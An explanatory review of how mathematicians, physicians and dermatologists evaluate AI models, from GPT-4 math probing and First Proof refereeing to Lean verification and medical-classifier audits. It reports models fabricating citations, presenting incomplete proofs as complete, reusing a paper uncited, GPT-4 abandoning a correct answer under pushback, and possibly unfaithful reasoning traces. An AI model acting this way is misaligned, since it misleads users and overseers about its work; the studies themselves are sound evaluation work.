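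For example, he asked GPT-4 for a set of at least five prime numbers whose smallest number equals the size of the set. GPT-4 gave 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, which is correct because the set has five numbers and the smallest is 5.

The answer would have earned full marks on a benchmark, but Gowers thought the choice of numbers was strange. Most mathematicians would take the first five primes from 5 upwards, which are 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The numbers GPT-4 chose are six apart, and many articles use them as an example of evenly spaced primes. Gowers suspected that GPT-4 had recalled a well-known set that happened to fit.

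Gowers then asked the same question with "at least 6" in place of "at least 5". The obvious method still works and gives the seven primes 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. GPT-4 left out 29 and wrote that the set had six members and a smallest member of 7, and that these two numbers were therefore equal. When Gowers replied that 6 does not equal 7, GPT-4 answered that no such set could exist, because the smallest member would have to be at least 6 and 6 is not prime. It apparently did not check 7, the smallest number in its previous answer.

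On a benchmark, this would count as one right answer and one wrong one. The follow-up suggests that the right answer didn't come from a method that GPT-4 could apply to the next case. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 had memorised the first set, and nobody could confirm that without access to the training text.

Gowers saw GPT-4 do the same elsewhere, stating an example first and justifying it afterwards instead of first working out what the example had to look like. If the example was wrong, the justification usually had obvious flaws. When he asked for a network of eight points with each joined to three others, GPT-4 gave the corners and edges of a cube, a standard example. When he asked for each point to be joined to five others, it did far worse, often listing A as a neighbour of B but not B as a neighbour of A. A mathematician might put the eight points in a ring and join every pair that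 is not next to each other, which gives each point five neighbours.

Gowers thought GPT-4 might be presenting examples before checking them because it was imitating mathematical texts, which tend to use that order. Asking the model to describe a strategy first helped only a little. Newer models can search for an example in their reasoning traces before presenting one, so this finding may not apply to them.

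### Did anyone see more than recall?

Gowers did find some behaviour that was hard to explain as imitation. GPT-4 was very good at differentiating functions, which suggested to him that it could generalise to some extent. It also evaluated a sum of logarithms almost perfectly by combining two tricks. But when he asked about a different, similar-looking sum, GPT-4 incorrectly rewrote it into a form that fitted the earlier solution. He took this as a strong sign that GPT-4 had seen the first sum before.

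Wenda Li, the expert in formal mathematics, was more positive. He varied ProofWiki problems in ways unlikely to appear in the training text. He asked GPT-4 to define the terms it had used, removed assumptions to see whether it could identify which ones mattered, and replaced variables with specific numbers. He concluded that in a couple of simple cases GPT-4 understood the mathematics "beyond mere memorisation".

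The published conversations support this less well than Li suggests. In one problem, a and b are positive whole numbers, and no positive whole-number power of a equals a positive whole-number power of b. The task was to prove that the logarithm of a to base b is irrational, or not a fraction. Li asked whether the proof still worked if a and b could be any positive real numbers. GPT-4 said it did, and Li accepted this as a generalisation of the result.

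The generalised statement is false. Let a be 1/4 and b be 2. Positive powers of 1/4 are below 1 and positive powers of 2 are above 1, so they are never equal. But the logarithm of 1/4 to base 2 is −2, which is rational. Li next asked whether the logarithm could be negative, and GPT-4 gave this same logarithm as an example. Neither pointed out that it refuted what GPT-4 had just claimed.

Li's other main problem was to prove Chebyshev's inequality, which states that a random quantity is k or more standard deviations from its average with probability at most 1/k². GPT-4's answer cited Chebyshev's inequality itself, written with different variable names. Li credited it with matching up the variables, but an examiner would probably say it had proved nothing.

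Li's best evidence came from substituting numbers for k. GPT-4 correctly said that √2 − 2 is negative and that the inequality therefore doesn't apply. When Li tried (√2 − 2)², it correctly said that the value was positive, but gave it as 0.1716 instead of about 0.343. Li describes this calculation as correct. When he asked whether it was sure, GPT-4 apologised, said that the value was 0, and immediately calculated it as about 0.343. Li suggests that training on human feedback had taught the model to assume that people are right. It is harder to conclude that GPT-4 had a firm understanding when one question made it withdraw its correct answer that the value was positive.

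Readers can find these slips only because Collins and colleagues published the full conversations. If they had published only the experts' conclusions, Li's would have seemed as well supported as Hart's.

### How far the findings reach

Collins and colleagues warn that their sample is small, that all three models came from one company, and that experts' expectations can shape both what they ask and how they interpret the answers. Gowers looked for the point where GPT-4 fails, Li looked for signs of understanding, and each found what he was looking for. The experts also knew which model they were questioning and had no other model for comparison, so the case studies lack the rating study's safeguards.

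In the rating study, the researchers also capped each response at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so a long proof could stop in the middle.

These findings are about models from 2022 and 2023. They show what this kind of questioning can reveal, but they are a poor guide to current models, which are far better at mathematics.

### Playwrights and a script-writing program

Collins and colleagues also cite a study from a field where answers can't be marked right or wrong. In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) had 15 theatre and film professionals write scripts with a program called Dramatron. Most of the researchers were at DeepMind, which also built the language model behind Dramatron. Models at the time could take in about 1,500 words at once, much less than a play, so Dramatron works in stages. The writer supplies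 a short summary of the story, and the program generates a title, characters, a list of scenes, location descriptions and finally the dialogue. The writer can edit or regenerate the text at any stage.

Each session lasted about two hours, including an interview, and the professionals earned £100 an hour. All of them found the program useful for inspiration and noticed that it sometimes got stuck in loops. Their more specific criticisms drew on their training. The characters announced what they wanted, which left no subtext, and one participant said that an actor would struggle to find a character's needs. Another said that the program didn't account for what can be staged, and gave a cat as an example. Many noticed gender bias in the scripts, and one said that the female lead was defined by her relationships with other characters.

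The professionals also disagreed with each other. One wanted to cut much of the repetition in the scripts, while another thought it left room for subtext. Mirowski and colleagues could report which qualities mattered to the professionals, but not a shared verdict on whether the scripts were good.

Some comments led directly to changes in the program. Participants found the dialogue inconsistent from one scene to the next, because Dramatron wrote each scene without seeing the dialogue of the others. The researchers then began to include a summary of the previous scene. Revising a tool during a study is a good way to improve it, but it makes the evaluation less reliable because later participants judge a different program from earlier ones. The participants' praise should also be discounted somewhat, since they were talking to the people who had built the program and were paying them. Still,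 five of the scripts were performed at the Edmonton Fringe festival in August 2022.

### Later studies

*Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) is similar to CheckMate in design but larger, with 604 rated conversations. Its evaluators chose tasks that matched their academic backgrounds and talked with four models: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5. Five people tested each combination of model, task type and language (Chinese or English).

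The same evaluators did the same task with every model, whereas CheckMate gave its evaluators a new problem each time. Using the same task prevents a model from looking good because it got an easy problem, but evaluators may learn from the first conversation and ask better questions in the fourth. Collins and colleagues changed the problem to avoid this. The evaluators were current or former postgraduates, so the study draws on less expertise than its size might suggest.

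*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) is the stronger study on expertise. Between 1 April and 15 May 2026, 49 research mathematicians, 35 of them at a workshop in Leipzig, wrote questions for a benchmark. They based the questions on published research but went beyond what a paper could present. They could chat with the models that the benchmark tested, and many did. The main results are still scores on fixed questions, so it is part benchmark and part interactive study.

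One of its key findings is that each model's performance varied greatly between runs. An expert who has one conversation with a model therefore sees only one of the ways it could have gone. Hart's repeated attempts at the same problem are a better example for expert case studies to follow than a single exchange, however well chosen the questions.

Other mathematicians have started to question models while doing their own research. In *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025), researchers worked with GPT-5-pro on a problem in convex analysis, used blue text for the ideas that came mostly from the model, and published the full chat with comments on some of the model's mistakes. The model suggested the key conjecture and proved some of the smaller results, but the researchers had to supervise it closely.

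*Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) describes a similar routine. The author gave GPT-5 Pro a theorem and its proof, asked for a sharper result, and waited up to 25 minutes for each reply. He checked every reply and, when he found a mistake, explained it to the model and continued. In 2023, explaining a mistake often led to a frustration cycle, but here it was a normal part of the work. Both accounts describe successes, however, and mathematicians have little reason to publish their unsuccessful conversations with a model.

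## What do experts find in the reasoning and results of current models?

The hardest short-answer benchmarks can no longer show whether the best language models are improving at mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% for the model it launched in September 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that a better model can't score noticeably higher.

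FrontierMath grades only final answers, so a score of 98% also gives little information about how a model reached them. Someone has to read the model's work to find that out.

### Reading a model's traces

In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the fourteen mathematicians who read o3-mini-high's reasoning traces all found the model extremely knowledgeable. They gave about two-thirds of the 29 traces at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant theorems. The model could often bring in the right theorems even when a problem's author had deliberately disguised the techniques needed, which is hard to explain as pure memorisation.

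But about 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, which are invented or misremembered facts. The model would name a formula and then get it wrong, sometimes writing "(…)" for a part it couldn't produce. One mathematician compared the model to a keen graduate student who can name many results but hasn't absorbed them.

Ho and colleagues use "cheesing" to mean reaching a right answer without the reasoning the problem's author intended. A substantial minority of the 13 successes involved cheesing. Only about 18% of the failures came very close to a solution.

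The readers disagreed about how human the reasoning looked. In some traces, the model tried quick experiments, as a curious mathematician might. In one, it repeatedly wrote that it had finished, and at times expressed doubt and redid the arithmetic.

The percentages are rough even for o3-mini-high, because OpenAI ran these attempts with its own software on a subset of the problems. They also don't describe models from late 2026. But referees have found the same combination of wide knowledge and careless follow-through in much stronger models.

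### From answers to proofs

Guessing helps a model less when the task is to write a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) evaluated 11 leading models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires detailed proofs, and concluded that the models had substantial limitations in writing rigorous proofs. That conclusion soon became outdated. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, an OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

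First Proof is harder than an olympiad because its questions come from mathematicians' own unpublished research. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in the first batch, from February 2026, but experts found only two correct. OpenAI entered a model still in training and said that at least six of its proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had chosen the best of several attempts for some problems.

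The organisers had let anyone take part and had not graded the entries. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much a person had guided the AI. For the second batch, they ran the systems themselves.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

In the new procedure, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each contributor supplied a problem and a private proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, they also wrote a statement about what was new in their argument and how hard the problem was. Each AI system then had 24 hours to attempt all ten problems without human help.

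One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, for example to check and revise a draft. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 30 expert referees saw the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so they didn't know which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each solution, and the organisers combined their reports into one of four verdicts. The line between minor and major revisions depended on whether the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without a second review. A correct proof could not fall below minor revisions, however badly it was written.

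The table counts the verdicts.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Either of the first two verdicts counts as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service kept it from answering one problem, which both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot solved. Technical faults also corrupted the Momus run, so its nine rejections are weak evidence about Gemini.

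These problems are not a fair sample of mathematical research. The eight-page limit leaves out long projects. The contributors had also tried the problems beforehand on several other models, which solved none of the ten within a 30-minute limit. The set may therefore be harder for AI than typical questions with short proofs.

### Recall or derivation?

The contributors' statements recorded which idea a proof needed and where it came from. Referees could use these statements to judge whether a system had found the idea, found a different one or borrowed it.

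Richard Schwartz's problem was about Möbius bands, which you can make by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He had recently proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked for a similar result about a different kind of band, built from triangles that may stretch and shrink, so citing his theorem would not be enough. He wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

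Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and reused its terms and even its labels, T, B, D and H, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism. One referee, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking" that Moonshot's solution cited two older works on the subject but not his.

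Gowers could only suspect that GPT-4 had recalled a familiar set of primes, but these labels leave little doubt about the source. The labels don't show whether ProofCouncil remembered the paper from training or downloaded it, since the systems could fetch some papers during the test. Adapting the proof also took some skill. Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do it fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might need years.

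Other solutions were more original. One problem concerned an equation for heat with random noise and an extra push wherever the temperature is zero. The question was whether its behaviour could settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it couldn't. ProofCouncil proved this using a different method and established a stronger result in the process. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

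A third problem shows why it can be hard to say what counts as a solution. Some people hold shares that add up to 1, and each attends a meeting independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the number of people and their shares, those present hold a total share of at least p with probability at least p. This condition fails for p = 0.4. If three people hold a third each, at least two must attend for the total to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

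Nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved that the statement holds for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to an almost 40-year-old conjecture about sums of numbers. No system found this connection, which the contributors considered their main idea. ProofCouncil instead showed that the statement fails for most values above 1/3 and holds for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It also proved the statement for 2/6, 2/7, 2/8 and so on, which appears to be a new result. The referees passed this answer, although it mostly covers different values of p from the contributors' proof. An automatic comparison with the contributors' answer would probably have marked it wrong.

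### Confident gaps

Referees repeatedly complained that solutions covered routine steps in great detail but were vague about the hardest one. In a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra), ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent a long time on easy material, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited works unrelated to the claim.

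Its solution to Larry Guth's geometry problem deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the theorem was essentially the statement Guth had asked for. For another problem, Momus made up a definition and attributed it to a paper written before mathematicians had defined the concept in that setting.

Someone who knows the literature can easily catch these inventions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler mistake in its attempt at the heat problem. It cited a result that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for every one. In mathematics, "almost every" allows exceptions if they are negligible in total, and ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty. The model presented its solution as complete, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

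The instructions may explain part of this confidence. The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included the words "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", and the published summaries don't mention the model admitting a gap in any of its four rejected solutions. ProofCouncil and Moonshot, which relied mainly on the same model, each produced a rejected solution that stated it was incomplete. But these are only a handful of cases, and a harness changes more than just the prompt.

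### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof repeated the test with newer systems and ten new problems, whose proofs could be up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for submitting nothing, so a wrong proof could now score lower than no submission.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results, with a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. A harness called MerLean solved four, and Siege, which Anthropic built around Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and solved none.

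Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, a lower rate than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten. Abstaining is valuable if the remaining answers are more reliable, which these results don't show. With so few problems, the difference between the models could be chance, and it is unknown how Siege's five missing answers would have scored.

First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in the second batch. The increase is two, from seven to nine, if ProofCouncil gets credit for the problem it lost to the service errors. Otherwise it is three, from six to nine. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* had earlier given the best system's score as "six or seven". The problems were also different, so neither increase is a precise measure of improvement.

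The referees still criticised many aspects of correct work. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition. According to First Proof, citations have improved substantially since the previous batch, when referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

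### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

First Proof needed 30 referees to grade a few dozen solutions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, including the claimed proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A typical result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

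In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They also point out that 372 successes out of 4,000 is a much lower rate than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

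*Mathematics in the age of AI* describes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks for the cost, the amount of human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the results. OpenAI's figures give the cost and a rough success rate, but less information about quality. They also describe problems that OpenAI selected, and a reader who sees only the successes can't tell how a model would do on an ordinary open question. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) therefore tests models on randomly sampled conjectures.

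Mathematicians' reactions ranged from amazement to anger. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a certain region. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who proved this would instantly get a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Gowers had already told Sky News that AI had gone from mediocre doctoral student to top researcher within a year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. In 2023, he had seen GPT-4 output the claim that 6 equals 7.

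Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations and some results that other people had already proved.

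Terence Tao shared a statement from a group that campaigns for human mathematics. The statement called OpenAI's release of AI-written math papers a show of power instead of scholarship and urged researchers to stop working with the company. An independent panel of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on how to publish the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed them.

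Most of these judgements are first impressions of a few papers. The people quoted also had reasons to be upset that were unrelated to whether the proofs are right. For example, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. He had also accused OpenAI of using his unpublished ideas in an earlier proof, which OpenAI denies. Specific reports, such as the duplicated results, are more informative than general verdicts because other mathematicians can check them.

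### What a proof checker settles

About 300 of the manuscripts, or 42%, come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and every step of their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic and from results it has already accepted. It rejects an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a theorem that doesn't exist, so it would catch the most common faults in First Proof.

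The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and these versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts all lacked Lean proofs. This is only weak evidence that formal checking works. About 58% of the manuscripts have no Lean proof, so three withdrawals picked at random would all lack one about one time in five.

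Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, someone translating the theorem that no two positive cubes add up to another cube might forget to write "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a model could then validly disprove the formal statement even though the original theorem is true. Only someone who reads the formal statement and knows what was intended will notice the mistake. When Leech and colleagues wrote their analysis, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

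The check is easier when people have written the statement in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does this for open problems in the style of the mathematician Paul Erdős, so a model only has to supply a proof that Lean accepts. But this approach rules out most research mathematics, because mathematicians must be able to state each problem using the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, with at most short additions.

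Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. A valid formal proof of each result would not have shown that the announcement was wrong. Finding the old papers was still useful work.

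A kernel is even less able to check whether a theorem is worth proving. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats recognising which questions matter as the core of research. First Proof doesn't test this either, and its organisers write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Epoch AI listed interesting conjectures among the things its 2025 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could not assess.

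### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeta function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than a person could check by hand.

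A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The verifiers also confirmed that the proof used no unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

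This case is close to ideal for formal checking. The statement is short and famous, experts had long agreed on its meaning, and nobody doubted its importance. Very few of the problems in OpenAI's release have all these advantages.

Even so, Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments, and mathematicians are trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was excited by the news but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The $1 million prize for the problem depends partly on whether mathematicians generally accept the proof at least two years after publication.

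The result that had amazed Kontorovich six weeks earlier now follows from the proof. OpenAI's manuscript claimed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger, because it says the important zeros all have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's argument may still contain methods that are useful elsewhere, but someone has to read it to find out.

### Research without a proof checker

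Most fields have nothing like Lean, so experts have to judge correctness as well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave unpublished machine learning research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can produce working code without producing a finding that specialists accept. A benchmark that tested only the engineering would have missed this failure.

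### What a written argument can't show

Referees can find a gap in a proof by reading the model's output, but the cause of the gap is harder to establish. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that doesn't exist, perhaps because it had confused two real ones, or perhaps because a sentence of that form usually comes at that point in a proof. The referees could see only the sentence, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

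A reasoning trace provides more evidence than a polished proof, but it is also output. A model's activations could determine its answer early, and the reasoning it then writes out could have no effect on that answer. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that o3-mini-high's traces may have been unfaithful in this way, but they did not investigate whether they were. When their mathematicians called the model curious or lacking in creativity, they were describing its writing, just as Kramnik was describing AlphaZero's moves.

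Experts can sometimes use outside knowledge to learn more about a model's reasoning than its text states. For example, Schwartz's labels revealed a source that was not mentioned in the solution. One could also delete or alter a step in a trace and see whether the final answer changes, which is similar to patching the activations of a chess network.

A more direct approach would combine the referees' work with probes. Mathematicians could mark which steps in a set of proofs are valid and which only sound convincing, and practitioners could test whether probes can distinguish the two from the model's activations. If they can, the model has information about its own gaps that is missing from its confident prose.

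Lack of access is the main obstacle to doing this with the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' internals, and even raw traces like those Ho and colleagues obtained in 2025 are usually unavailable. For the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI released only shortened summaries of the model's reasoning, and only for ten of the results. Outside researchers can inspect Kimi K3's activations, but every proof it produced for First Proof contained major errors, so they could use it to study how a model goes wrong. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to identify how they fail.

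## What do physicians and biologists find in models of their own fields?

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model produced readable if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma than for other patients. A hospital that followed that rule might have sent home people who needed urgent care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case and reanalyses some of the project's data with a newer method.

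### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana (2017) remarks in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule looks odd even to someone with no medical training, but the team needed physicians to explain it. At the next project meeting, the physicians said the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Fewer of them died because their treatment was so fast and aggressive.

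Asthma is therefore a shortcut in this data, a cue that predicts well for the wrong reason. Accuracy tests could not reveal this, because the test patients came from the same data as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% will do well on the test set, and one that predicts 20% will do badly. A hospital needs the 20% figure to decide whom to admit, but it can't estimate that figure from the data if hospitals almost never sent such patients home.

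The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived, so 0.5 is chance. The team still chose logistic regression. They were sure the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also got especially aggressive treatment, the network might have predicted a lower risk for them because they were pregnant.

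The team could have checked the network's use of asthma by changing that one entry in patients' records and comparing the predictions. But such a check only tests patterns someone thinks to look for, and the team thought of asthma because a different model had happened to produce a rule about it.

For the newer analysis, Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up separate contributions from each input:

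log odds of death = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve that a physician can inspect on a graph. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, with 46 inputs per patient. The model's readability did not make it less accurate on this problem, since its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for the more opaque random forests.

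In the graphs, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with the other two conditions also got earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation. Another graph was strangely flat for heart rates between 40 and 120. No patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the hospitals had entered normal rates as 0. Anyone who knows that a normal adult heart rate is about 60 to 100 will notice that something is wrong, but a program that only minimises prediction error does not check for such problems.

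An expert can repair such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. Caruana warns against deleting the asthma column from the data instead, presumably because related inputs such as wheezing would take over part of its effect. He also points out that an insurer should use the pattern if it wants to estimate how many patients will die under normal care. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the decision the model will inform, so physicians need to know that decision to recognise one.

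### Skin images that change a classifier's verdict

Unlike a patient's record, a photograph has no named entries, only pixels. The usual tool for image models is a saliency map, a form of attribution that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. It shows where a classifier is sensitive but not whether colour, texture or shape matters there. Researchers can learn more from a counterfactual image. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) defines this as an artificial image with minimal, realistic changes that make a classifier alter its decision.

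DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used such images to study five programs that classify skin lesions as either melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, or harmless lesions that resemble it. Their preprint is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and the journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the programs, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are phone apps for the public. DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and the fifth is a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a separate set of 282 images that could not have been in their training data.

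For each classifier, the researchers trained one image generator on dermoscopic images, which come from a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and another on clinical images, which come from ordinary cameras. Each generator takes a photograph and must produce an image that looks like a real photograph, gets the requested classification from the classifier, and stays close enough to the original that the generator can approximately recover it.

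For each photograph, the generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. The researchers compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original, so that any flaw the generator adds to all its images would appear in both and not be mistaken for a cue. They also changed the method because an earlier version could alter details irrelevant to the classifier.

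Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible artefacts. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, each with one pair of altered images per classifier. The dermatologists then assessed the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which image it had classified as malignant. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. For the first 100 pairs they described the differences in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so assessing all 960 took each dermatologist about 24 hours.

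The table shows some of the differences they found and how the study judges them as evidence of melanoma.

| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network in the lesion | Influenced three of the five on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Sound |
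| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Influenced some, most clearly the competition model | Sound |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction varied | Debatable: may indicate age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | Debatable: may indicate where on the body the lesion is |
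| Pinker image | Direction varied | Almost certainly unsound: depends on lighting or camera |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical images | Concerning: may reflect skin tone, lighting or camera |

Darker lesions were the most common difference for all five classifiers, so they use the main sign that dermatologists use. Some of their mistakes were reasonable for the same reason. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists among the researchers would have biopsied it. Scanoma made another mistake partly because the surrounding skin lacked visible grooves, a reason few dermatologists would defend.

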